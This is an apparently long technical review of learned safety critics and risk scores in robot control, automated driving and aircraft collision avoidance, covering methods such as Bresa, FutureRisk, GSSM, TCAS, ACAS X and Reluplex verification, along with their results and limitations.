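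1. The task policy chooses a movement, such as 3 centimetres to the left.
2. The controller divides the movement into small steps.
3. Before each small step, the critic scores that step from the arm's latest measured state.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold, the controller abandons the movement and the recovery policy chooses the next one.

The program trains on the part of the movement that the arm completed, not the full intended movement. The critic also needed examples of small movements. When its first recordings contained mostly large ones, learning suffered badly because the critic had to evaluate step sizes that were rare in those recordings.

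One test was simulated navigation between obstacles. In the other, a simulated arm felt its way through a maze with a peg, without vision, past three loose balls. A contact force above 30 newtons counted as a violation, a limit that Zhang and colleagues chose as a compromise between safety and success. The comparison method, a close relative of Recovery RL, checked each movement only once. The counts are averages over 12 training runs:

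| Task | Successes, checked once → Bresa | Violations, checked once → Bresa |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 120 episodes | 12.5 → 61.8 | 2.1 → 1.1 |
| Maze, 500 episodes | 10.5 → 81.6 | 271 → 166 |

Even with Bresa, a third of the training episodes in the maze ended in a violation. The gap in navigation successes may depend on the settings. When Zhang and colleagues varied the discount factors, both methods had a similar number of successes, but Bresa consistently had fewer violations.

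The best of the 12 maze agents completed 196 of 200 simulated runs, with two violations. After more training, it completed all ten runs on a real arm without a violation, even when a person pushed the arm with a stick. Ten clean runs are encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that had violations in 26 per cent of runs would complete ten without one about one time in twenty.

Zhang and colleagues don't prove that their method is safe. They acknowledge that it needs a large set of recordings (50,000 steps for the maze, 6,034 of them violations) and depends heavily on its settings. With the maze's discount of 0.675 and threshold of 0.45, even a perfect critic would block a guaranteed violation at most two decisions ahead. Checking more often catches drift but doesn't extend this range.

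### A fixed horizon and a gentler gate

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a safety critic without the safety Bellman equation. Their program labels each recorded state by whether the robot stayed up for the next H steps, and the critic learns to predict that label. The critic isn't trained on its own estimates, so errors can't build up from one estimate to the next.

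Several measures deal with the shortage of failures. The program stores unsafe examples separately and draws 80 per cent of each training batch from them, so that the critic keeps learning from old failures as the robot improves. Imminent failures count for more than distant ones. Five networks make separate predictions, and the critic averages the most pessimistic ones.

The gate adjusts an action instead of replacing it. Let h be the safety score, with 0.5 as the lowest acceptable value. The gate requires

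h(next) − 0.5 ≥ 0.5 · (h(now) − 0.5)

so the margin above 0.5 may at most halve at each step, from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.6. If the proposed action u₀ would lower the score faster, the program changes it to

u = u₀ + d · g / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ)

Here g describes how the score responds to small changes in the action, d is the predicted shortfall, σ is the disagreement among the networks and λ is a constant. The formula takes little computation. It is also differentiable, so training can backpropagate through it and teach the policy to propose actions that need no correction.

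The correction shrinks as σ grows, so it is smaller when the networks disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. With the published λ of 1,000, this shrinkage matters only where the score barely changes with the action, but there the score also gives little information about which way to correct it.

Ju and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with disturbed commands and with pushes twice as strong as in training. It generally stayed up more often than a robot without a gate or one with a learned gate that looks a single step ahead. They also compared the critic with SafeFall, a 2025 method for predicting falls. One step lasts 0.02 seconds:

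| Measure | Flat ground, SafeFall → new critic | Uneven ground, SafeFall → new critic |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe | 16.8% → 8.0% | 24.8% → 17.6% |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe | 1.6% → 7.4% | 1.3% → 6.1% |
| Average warning before a fall | 12 → 30 steps | 17 → 25 steps |

The new critic missed fewer falls and warned earlier, but raised more false alarms. The share of falls it missed more than doubled on ground unlike the ground it was trained on. The table should be read with some caution, because the paper also reports 62 per cent accuracy for the critic on flat ground, which is too low to be consistent with these error rates.

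People still choose the horizon, and a stumble that leads to a fall just after it gets the label "safe". Of the four lengths tested, 25 steps (half a second) worked best overall. A horizon of one step made the critic short-sighted, and one of 50 made it overcautious. But the paper's list of settings gives the horizon, H, as 5, so it is unclear which value produced the main results.

The halving rule resembles a control barrier function, which can support a proof of safety when its conditions hold in every state. Here a network has only learned to satisfy those conditions approximately on recorded data, and Ju and colleagues prove nothing about states outside that data. None of these designs uses an exhaustive check of the network's output, although such checks exist, notably for aircraft collision avoidance.

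### What a statistical bound promises

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee with less computation, because it measures the critic's errors without analysing the network. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies it to a critic whose score is positive when a state is safe. The method runs the backup policy from held-out states and records how much the critic overrated each state's safety. The gate then subtracts a margin from every score and switches to the backup policy when the result is zero or less. With 99 held-out states and a target of 95 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error.

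If a new state is drawn in the same way as the held-out ones, its true safety is at least as high as the reduced score with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This holds however inaccurate the network is, because a worse critic gets a larger margin.

The 95 per cent is an average over states, so the errors may be concentrated in the states where they do the most harm. If 4 per cent of states are dangerous and the critic rates all of them as safe, the bound still holds. The 95 per cent is also an average over possible sets of held-out states. For a single set of 99, the true figure typically differs from 95 per cent by about two percentage points.

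*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates its critic against missed failures. A robot handles a bottle, and the error measure is large when the critic assigned a low failure probability to a movement that caused a spill. This is closer to a coverage guarantee, but it still requires new cases to come from the same source as those used for calibration.

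Adding the margin can itself break that condition, because the gate then switches earlier and the robot visits different states from those in the calibration set, as Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore add a second stage, which runs the finished system from new random starting points and bounds the chance of failure over a whole run. That bound covers the system as tested. If the agent keeps training against the critic, the engineers have to calibrate again, because the agent may move towards the critic's errors.

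*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the gate's caution as the robot runs, based on observed errors. Under its theorem, the bound on the next safety score holds for a chosen share of steps in the long run, say 95 per cent, but the other 5 per cent could all fall in a single stretch. According to the paper, the method doesn't prevent every unsafe action, but such an action need not end in failure, since the robot may still be able to recover.

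## Fixed formulas and learned risk scores tested on the same crashes

Researchers mostly compared the learned critics in robotics with other learned critics. Driving researchers also compare learned scores with formulas, by calculating several scores for the same drives and checking which ones identify the crashes.

### AUROC

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen crash scores higher than a randomly chosen drive without a crash, with ties counting as half. Suppose two crashes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three drives without a crash score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each crash with each of the other drives gives six pairs. The crash scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

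AUROC needs no threshold, so it can compare a score measured in seconds with one expressed as a probability. But it doesn't show whether a warning would have come in time. Yan, Feng and colleagues propose a stricter test in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*. They replay a recorded drive, find the moment after which no manoeuvre could have prevented the crash, and require an alarm by then.

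The test used three simulated scenarios, two of which ended in a crash. Time-to-collision (TTC), with a limit of 1 second, missed both crashes. In the first, the other car was still in the next lane, and in the second, the car ahead was faster. A formula that assumes worst-case behavior from other drivers caught the first crash but gave a false alarm during ordinary overtaking. It missed the second crash because it treats each car as a circle. A larger circle would produce more false alarms, and a smaller one would produce more misses. Three chosen scenarios can't show how often such errors occur.

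### FutureRisk and eight other scores

In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared nine scores on a test set of 1,656 four-second drives from DeepAccident, a collection of simulated accidents. They are a different team from the one that wrote *MESA*. Their own score, FutureRisk, combines a formula with a neural network.

The table also gives AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A random score's AUPRC roughly equals the share of drives that end in a collision, which is about 0.20 in this dataset.

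| Score | Type | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | Formula | 0.529 | 0.199 |
| GSSM | Learned | 0.567 | 0.226 |
| TTC from the recorded movements | Formula | 0.646 | 0.350 |
| The formula that supplies FutureRisk's training target | Formula | 0.648 | 0.372 |
| Clustering of recorded sequences | Learned | 0.662 | 0.452 |
| Post-encroachment time | Formula | 0.667 | 0.303 |
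| TTC projected forward, without turning | Formula | 0.684 | 0.424 |
| TTC projected forward, with turning | Formula | 0.685 | 0.425 |
| FutureRisk | Hybrid | 0.793 | 0.490 |

Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

Both purely learned scores had a lower AUROC than the better TTC formulas, and RSS was hardly better than chance. The comparison was uneven, however, because Luo and colleagues trained FutureRisk and retrained the clustering method on DeepAccident, but applied GSSM as its developers had released it, trained on real traffic.

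The scores also used different information. FutureRisk and the TTC in the third row use the movements that actually followed, up to and including any crash. The forward projections use only the present motion, and RSS uses only the present speeds and gap. FutureRisk therefore rates a finished drive, and its 0.793 doesn't measure advance warning.

A formula with access to the crash itself should score much higher than 0.646. It checks at separate instants whether the outlines of two vehicles overlap, so it can miss contacts that the simulator recorded. The outlines also overlapped in 286 drives that the simulator labelled collision-free. The low score partly reflects these conflicting definitions of a collision, so it is weak evidence of how well TTC works as a warning.

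### How FutureRisk limits its network

FutureRisk starts with a formula for the time that a driver needs to deal with another vehicle:

safety time = reaction time + closing speed / available braking + a margin for uncertainty

With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 8 m/s, braking of 8 m/s² and no margin, the safety time is 2 seconds. The program then calculates the risk as follows:

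1. A network multiplies the safety time by a factor between one half and two, so here the result lies between 1 and 4 seconds. This is the median of a range of possible safety times, and the network also sets the width of the range within fixed limits.
2. Another part of the network estimates when a critical event will occur. This means a collision or an evasive manoeuvre harder than 95 per cent of those recorded in similar interactions.
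3. The program combines the two estimates into a risk, which is high if the event is likely to come sooner than the safety time allows.
4. A final correction multiplies the odds of danger by a factor between 1/7.4 and 7.4. It can move a risk of 0.5 to anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88.
5. The program combines the risks R₁, R₂ and so on from all surrounding vehicles:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…

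Ten vehicles with a risk of 0.05 each give a combined risk of 0.40. Luo and colleagues therefore compare drives only when the surrounding traffic is the same.

The limits in steps 1 and 4 hold for any input and any network weights, so an engineer can check them from the formula without analysing the network. If the formula gives 2 seconds, faulty training cannot reduce the median safety time to 0.5 seconds.

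But step 2 has no such limit. If the network wrongly assigns a critical event a probability near zero, the risk before correction falls to its minimum of 0.0001, and the correction can raise it only to about 0.0007. The hybrid can therefore miss a danger completely while staying within all its bounds.

Luo and colleagues attribute about 70 per cent of each score to the physical formula. They calculate this from the size of the final correction relative to the score before correction. But that earlier score already includes the network's estimate of when the event will occur, so the figure overstates the formula's share.

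The unbounded part also seems to account for much of the improvement. AUROC was 0.648 for the purely physical formula and 0.731 with the learned event times and an unadjusted safety time. The learned adjustments to the safety time raised it to 0.764, and the final correction raised it to 0.793. When the researchers stopped training the event times on recorded manoeuvres, AUROC rose to 0.821, but the score lost most of its ability to rank collision-free drives by how hard someone had to brake or swerve.

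### Two centimetres to the side

To test how the scores respond to small changes, Luo and colleagues took one collision and shifted the car's path sideways to 55 positions, up to 6 metres. TTC calculated from the recorded movements went from full risk to zero between two positions 2 centimetres apart, at a shift of about 2.15 metres. FutureRisk never changed by more than 0.019 between neighbouring positions.

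FutureRisk's score changes gradually, which avoids a flat region, but its changes over the 6 metres totalled only 0.19, so the scores for a collision and a wide miss differed by at most that much. If a designer added the score to a reward, this difference might be too small to outweigh a gain in progress.

In another test, FutureRisk gave 0.962 to a simulated car that collided after 0.6 seconds and 0.975 to one that did not collide within the four seconds. The second car ended up 3.4 metres from another vehicle and was still approaching it at about 4 m/s, so its high score is reasonable. TTC calculated from the recorded movements registered nothing because the recording ended before any contact.

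Among collision-free drives in DeepAccident, RSS correlated more strongly than FutureRisk with how hard the drivers had to brake or swerve (rank correlations of 0.363 and 0.276). A score that identifies crashes poorly can still be useful for ranking near-misses.

Luo and colleagues also tested the scores on a second simulated dataset, Bench2Drive, without retraining. Bench2Drive has no collision labels, so they created them with the same overlap test that some of the scores use. The clustering method reached 0.990, but Luo and colleagues mark this result as circular because the method's input defined the labels. FutureRisk scored 0.827 and GSSM 0.817, so FutureRisk lost most of its lead over GSSM when neither had trained on the dataset. FutureRisk's training target also comes from the overlap test, which may have helped it.

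### Learning what is normal

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, present GSSM, the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure. It avoids the shortage of crash data by learning from everyday driving. Given the speeds, directions and sizes of two vehicles, a network estimates the range of gaps that drivers normally keep. The basic score is the share of normal gaps that are larger than the present one:

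F = ½ · [1 − erf((ln s − μ) / (σ√2))]

Here s is the present gap, erf is the error function from statistics, and the network outputs μ and σ, which describe the usual gaps and their spread. If the median gap is 20 metres and σ is 0.5, a 20-metre gap scores 0.5, a 10-metre gap 0.92, and a 5-metre gap 0.997. The full measure then uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare events, to convert unusual closeness into a risk.

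In the team's own tests, GSSM was more accurate than earlier measures and warned sooner in rear-end, merging and crossing conflicts. But Li and colleagues object that how rare a situation is isn't always a good guide to how dangerous it is. If most drivers on a motorway follow 10 metres behind the car ahead at 30 m/s, GSSM would learn that this gap is normal. The 2019 car-following reward had a similar weakness, because it took its preferred headway from recorded drivers.

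### Learning from comparisons

Li and colleagues instead train a network on pairs of moments, where one is probably more dangerous than the other. Nobody has to assign a number to the danger. The pairs come from three sources:

- Two moments before the same crash or near-crash, where the later one counts as more dangerous.
- A moment from a dangerous drive and one from a normal drive.
- A recorded moment and an altered copy, for example with a smaller gap or a higher closing speed.

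If the network gives the two moments scores R₁ and R₂, the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference into a probability that the first is more dangerous:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

A score difference of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the known orderings, and an extra term ties the score at the moment of impact to a fixed high value.

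The training data contained 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers for a year. The program made about 10,000 pairs from these sequences in each round of training. Li and colleagues then tested the scores on held-out drives from the same study and on crashes from SHRP2, a larger study that they had not used for training.

The table shows the share of safe drives without a false alarm, averaged over thresholds that catch 90 to 100 per cent of dangerous drives. It also shows the average warning time at a threshold where at least 90 per cent of warnings are correct.

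| Score | No false alarm, 100-Car | Warning time, 100-Car | No false alarm, SHRP2 | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80.1% | 3.3 s | 52.0% | 1.8 s |
| Emergency index (a formula for the braking needed) | 83.9% | 3.5 s | 45.0% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 82.8% | 3.5 s | 76.5% | 2.6 s |
| Network trained on comparisons | 97.1% | 4.3 s | 85.9% | 6.0 s |

The learned scores performed best on real crashes here, especially on the unfamiliar dataset. But the network's advantage over GSSM practically disappeared at thresholds that caught at least 90 per cent of the SHRP2 crashes, where both had a precision of about 94 per cent.

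The safe drives from the 100-Car study may also have made the test easier than real traffic. Li and colleagues excluded drives in which a car braked harder than 1.5 m/s², to avoid including hidden dangers. A score could therefore do well partly by detecting calm driving, and the test would not measure how often it gave false alarms when a driver braked firmly but safely.

A much simpler combination performed nearly as well as the network on the 100-Car data. It was a weighted sum of the emergency index, GSSM and a formula for the time between two vehicles passing the same point. The program learned only the weights and scaling of each score from the comparisons. The sum avoided false alarms on 96.5 per cent of safe drives, although its warnings came 0.7 seconds later than the network's. An engineer can read the weights directly, but not the inner workings of GSSM, which is a neural network.

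Training on simulated drives alone gave a score of only about 20 per cent on the false-alarm measure. Adding simulated drives to a small set of real ones raised the score from about 71 to 84 per cent, but adding them to a large set made little difference. These results are a reason for caution about FutureRisk, because its training and test crashes all came from a simulator.

### A better formula

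TTC's poor results don't show that formulas in general are inferior. In *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate evasive acceleration, the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent a collision. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s from 50 metres away, and both are 2 metres wide. Braking in time requires 1 m/s², while moving 2 metres sideways in the 5 seconds available requires 0.16 m/s², so the score is at most 0.16 m/s². At 10 metres, braking would require 5 m/s² and moving aside 4 m/s².

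Evasive acceleration has no weights to tune. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 658 reconstructed real crashes and 44,180 conflicts that did not end in a crash. Over the last 1.5 seconds before impact, its AUROC was 0.934, while those of six other formulas ranged from 0.458 to 0.865. At 3 seconds before impact, its AUROC was only about 0.69, but still the highest of the group.

They also measured how long before impact each score began a warning that lasted until the crash. With each threshold set so that 1 per cent of the harmless conflicts exceeded it, the median warning time was 1.2 seconds for evasive acceleration, 0.6 for two-dimensional TTC and 0.4 for ordinary TTC. These times aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who counted from the first alarm even if it later stopped.

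One reason for the difference is that TTC can be lowest just before a conflict resolves. In one recorded merge, two-dimensional TTC fell to 1.64 seconds and then jumped to infinity. When it was lowest, the drivers needed only 0.07 m/s² of extra acceleration to avoid contact.

The main comparison included no learned score, so it doesn't show whether this formula would outperform one. The crashes and the harmless conflicts also came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Evasive acceleration is calculated for only two road users at a time and assumes that accelerating in any direction is equally easy, so the escape that requires the least acceleration may lead into a barrier. The car tailgating at the leader's speed still scores zero, because it needs no evasive action until the leader brakes.

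### Counting escape routes

A car with no room to manoeuvre is in danger even if it isn't yet on a collision course. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, proposed a score based on this idea, the safety-threat indicator. Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, published a revised version in 2024:

indicator = (escape routes on an empty road − escape routes in the present traffic) / escape routes on an empty road

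The program simulates many combinations of steering and acceleration and discards those that would make the car crash or leave the road. It then measures the space that the remaining movements cover. If traffic removes 65 per cent of that space, the indicator is 0.65. Unlike the risk field that used only the nearest vehicle, the indicator also rises when other vehicles box the car in.

The program can also rate one vehicle by removing it from the calculation and measuring how much space becomes free. This can understate the danger from vehicles that block the same route. If two cars both block the left lane, removing only one frees no space there, so each scores zero for that lane. The combined indicator does not have this problem.

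Cui and colleagues simulated 4,810 dangerous scenarios of five types and measured how long each score had stayed above its no-risk level before an accident. Averaged over the four types that led to accidents, this warning time was 3.69 seconds for the indicator, 1.38 seconds for the distance to the nearest vehicle in the car's path, and 0.83 seconds for TTC. TTC gave no warning when a car cut in from the side, but it gave 3.3 seconds when the car ahead slowed down, compared with 2.2 for the indicator.

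This measure favours the indicator because it counts any value above zero as a warning. The indicator's median in recorded ordinary traffic was 0.09, so an alarm set to go off above zero would sound at least half the time. The indicator also used the other vehicles' actual future movements, while TTC used only their current speeds.

### A controller trained on the indicator

The accident counts are better evidence. Cui and colleagues trained a controller that uses three cameras and can override an existing driving program by braking. The reward favored a low indicator value and progress, and penalized interventions. During training, the program predicted other vehicles' movements instead of using their actual future movements. For each type of accident, they trained the controller on one scenario and then tested it on all 1,000.

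| Scenario | Accidents without a controller | Prevented, indicator in the reward | Prevented, no indicator in the reward | Prevented by automatic braking based on TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car comes from behind and cuts in | 519 | 252 | 3 | 0 |
| A car ahead cuts in | 170 | 167 | 3 | 0 |
| The car ahead slows down | 118 | 103 | 102 | 108 |

The driving program had no accidents in the 810 scenarios with a crash between other cars ahead. When a car approached too fast from behind, braking made matters worse, so the researchers let the controller accelerate. It then prevented 282 of 770 accidents. Across all scenario types, it prevented 804 of 1,577, or about half. The published average of 67.8 per cent weights each type equally, regardless of how many accidents it caused.

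In the cut-in scenarios, controllers with the risk score in their reward did much better than those without it. In the slowdown scenarios, the score made almost no difference, and simple TTC braking did slightly better. The published collision rates subtract prevented accidents from the original total, so they don't separately show whether the controller caused new accidents in scenarios that had been safe.

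Calculating the risk score took 0.61 seconds on average, too slow for a planner that updates several times a second. The trained controller took 0.012 seconds because it used the camera images directly and no longer calculated the score.

### Prediction and training

Of the scores compared here, only the safety-threat indicator was used to train an agent in these studies. But Cui and colleagues measured its warning times on the original driving program, before any controller had trained on the indicator. None of the studies tests whether a score still separates crashes from safe drives after an agent has learned to lower it.

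A risk score can have a high AUROC and still be a poor training target. Suppose a score ranks 95 per cent of crashes above every safe drive but gives the other 5 per cent the lowest scores. Its AUROC is 0.95, but an agent trained to minimise it may move towards the behaviour that leads to those low-scoring crashes. The planners trained on the PDM Score showed a similar shift, driving against the traffic more often as their scores rose.

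FutureRisk's bounds would limit some of the damage. An agent could not gain from the network cutting the safety time to less than half the formula's value, but it could still gain wherever the network wrongly predicts no critical event. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train an agent on each score and recalculate the AUROC on that agent's own drives.

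## Aircraft collision avoidance: from written rules to optimised tables and neural networks

Airliners have carried a risk score since 1990, when the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) entered commercial service. The version on large airliners, TCAS II, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. Its main measure, like time-to-collision (TTC) for cars, is a distance divided by a closing speed.

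Nobody trains an agent to lower this score. An optimiser produces its successor, ACAS X, but ACAS X is the safety critic itself, not an agent trained to lower a critic's score. Researchers have compressed early versions of ACAS X into neural networks, so aviation has a written rule, an optimised table and a neural network for much the same task.

### How TCAS II chooses a command

TCAS sends out a radio signal once a second, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain that TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay of its reply, which usually also includes the aircraft's altitude. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

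The program then extends both flight paths in straight lines at their present velocities. Tau is the time until the aircraft are closest:

τ = range / closing speed

If a collision is 20 to 48 seconds away, depending on altitude, TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in the cockpit. At 15 to 35 seconds, it gives a command, such as "climb, climb", which the pilot carries out by hand. TCAS never commands a turn, because its estimate of the other aircraft's direction is too rough to choose between left and right.

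To choose a command, the program models one climb and one descent. In each, the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute, while the other aircraft flies straight on. The program picks the direction that leaves more separation, then the smallest change in vertical speed that still leaves enough. If both aircraft have TCAS, a data link prevents them from both climbing or both descending.

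Thresholds that trigger alerts earlier would give pilots more time but also cause more false alarms. Kuchar and Drumm warn that pilots who hear too many false alarms may stop trusting the system and ignore it.

### Half a mile apart with no warning

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude on almost parallel courses, 0.5 nautical miles (about 900 metres) apart, and closing at 10 knots:

τ = 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 hours = 180 seconds

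The highest threshold for a command is a tau of 35 seconds. At this closing speed, a rule based on tau alone gives no command until the aircraft are about 590 feet apart. Engineers define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The 180-second estimate is correct only if neither aircraft turns. If one turned towards the other and their closing speed increased at a third of g, they would meet in about 22 seconds. TTC has the same problem with the tailgating car.

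TCAS therefore also uses "modified tau", which Kuchar (2006), in *Evaluation of Proposed Changes to the ACAS Modified Tau Calculation*, gives as

τ_mod = (range² − DMOD²) / (range × closing speed)

or zero if the range is less than DMOD, a distance that engineers choose. In a setting that Kuchar plots, DMOD works out at about 1.1 nautical miles. Two aircraft half a mile apart are well inside that distance, so modified tau is zero and passes every time threshold, however slowly they are closing. TCAS still checks their altitudes before it gives a command.

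The effect of the repair depends on DMOD. With a DMOD of 0.4 miles, modified tau at a range of half a mile would be 65 seconds, which is still too long to trigger a command. It would fall to 35 seconds at about 0.45 miles, compared with 0.1 miles for plain tau.

Modified tau can also be more than 20 seconds too short when aircraft are already close and converging slowly. TCAS treats the time between modified tau and tau as the period in which a collision could happen, and predicts the vertical separation at its start and end. If the flight paths cross in altitude during that period, TCAS sets the predicted separation to zero. When modified tau is too short, TCAS may therefore predict a crossing at a time when one aircraft will be well above the other.

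In one of Kuchar's simulations, this led to a command to descend while the other aircraft was also descending, and the encounter ended in a near mid-air collision. An exact calculation of the time to collision, assuming acceleration at a third of g, produced a command to climb. But when Kuchar compared the formulas on 200,000 simulated encounters for each set of conditions, the exact one helped mainly in the highest altitude band and slightly increased the overall risk. Kuchar concluded that the results did not support either proposed replacement. The weakness remained, but nobody had identified a case of it in real operations.

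### ACAS X: costs in place of rules

TCAS plans on the assumption that pilots will respond in a standard way. In 2002, two aircraft equipped with it collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction and the other followed TCAS. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that reversing the command to the obedient crew would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers later added a rule for that situation. ACAS X replaces the collection of rules with a calculation:

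1. Engineers write a model of an encounter. It gives the probability of each possible state one second later, after each possible command, and includes pilots who respond late.
2. They assign costs. A near mid-air collision costs a great deal and a command costs a little. Reversing or strengthening an earlier command costs extra.
3. A program starts from the moment of possible collision and works backwards, finding the cheapest action in every state.
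4. It stores the results in a table, which the aircraft's computer consults once a second.

Step 3 is dynamic programming. If J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, then

J(s) = min over a [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)]

The sum covers the possible next states s′. The program already has their costs, so it does not need to list whole flight paths. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

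For example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near mid-air collision and 20 points for a command. In some state, the chance of a near mid-air collision is 0.5 per cent without a command and 0.1 per cent with one. The average penalty is 50 points without a command and 20 + 10 = 30 points with one, so the table contains the command. If the penalty for a command were 50 points, the total with a command would be 60, and the system would not issue one.

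People set this table's alarm threshold indirectly, by choosing the costs. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe six rounds in which experts examined the simulated results and asked for changes. The optimiser also found behaviour that surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to delay a command briefly, until it is clearer which of them will be higher.

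ACAS X falls between a fully hand-engineered score and a learned safety critic. People wrote the model and the costs, and an optimiser calculated the scores from them. Unlike critics trained on failures, it did not learn from crashes. Its developers used radar recordings of real flights to test it and to build the statistical models that generated further test encounters.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared both systems on the same simulated encounters. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of 46 per cent. (The article gives 47 per cent in one place and 54 in another, but 54 per cent is the share of the risk that remained.) ACAS X also gave 40 per cent fewer alerts overall, though not in every kind of traffic:

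| Type of encounter | Alerts from TCAS | Alerts from ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate vertical separation of 500 feet | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Deliberate vertical separation of 1,000 feet | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

Alerts on parallel approaches rose by more than a third because the model did not include such approaches. Two aircraft landing side by side are close together on purpose, but in the model they were treated like any other pair that might turn towards each other. The optimiser's solution was already the best for that model, so more computing time would not have corrected this.

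### Proving which commands are safe

The ACAS X family includes ACAS Xa, which commands climbs and descents for large crewed aircraft, and ACAS Xu, which commands turns for uncrewed aircraft. The ACAS Xa table is too large to check by reading, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked out when each command is safe independently of the table, then compared the table with their results.

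Take an aircraft in level flight that receives a command to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, the aircraft reaches that speed after 3.1 seconds and has gained 39 feet. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is

25t − 39 feet

The climbing aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The command is safe against another aircraft flying level at the first aircraft's starting height if the other aircraft is at least 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the limit becomes 10.6 seconds.

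Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas of this kind for almost all the commands and proved them correct with a computer program that checks each logical step. The proof assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed, and a pilot who follows the command. The formulas keep the pilot's delay and acceleration as symbols, so the proof doesn't have to be repeated for other values.

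They then checked all 648.6 billion combinations of values at which the table defines a command. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the command conflicted with the formulas at 2.3 per cent of these points (about 15 billion), even though a safe alternative existed. With no delay, it did so at 2.4 per cent. The remaining points were not all safe, since they include situations where no command could guarantee separation.

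In one conflict, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards an intruder 1,200 feet above it, which was descending at the same rate. Without a command, they would have passed each other's altitude about ten seconds before they came close horizontally. The table issued the command "do not climb". The aircraft levelled off below the intruder, which kept descending towards it, and a near mid-air collision followed about 20 seconds later. The developers traced the fault mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing and began to improve those estimates.

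A conflict does not prove that ACAS X would cause a collision, because the analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the same command indefinitely, whereas the real system can correct it a second later. The analysis also left out corrections that the aircraft's computer makes after consulting the table, such as those made when the ground is near. However, the comparison could also have missed conflicts, because it covered only the listed points, and in flight the computer interpolates between them.

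### Reluplex and the 45 networks

The ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit in certified aircraft computers. Engineers compressed an early version into 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of these networks for whole ranges of inputs, which testing can't do.

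Each network has 300 nodes of a type called ReLU. A node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A very small network with two such nodes might compute

y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

One can prove that y is never below 1 by checking the four combinations of active and inactive nodes. If x is between 0 and 1, both nodes are active and y = x + 1 − x = 1. If x is above 1, only the left-hand node is active and y = x. If x is negative, only the right-hand node is active and y = 1 − x. The two nodes can't both be inactive. Since y is at least 1 in every possible case, these four checks prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

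With 300 nodes there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It searches for an input that would break the property, letting individual nodes temporarily have wrong values and then repairing them. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a node only after repairing that node several times. If a complete search finds no such input, the property holds.

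Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table gives a selection:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the output is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
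| If the vertical separation is large, the output is never a strong turn | No answer in time |
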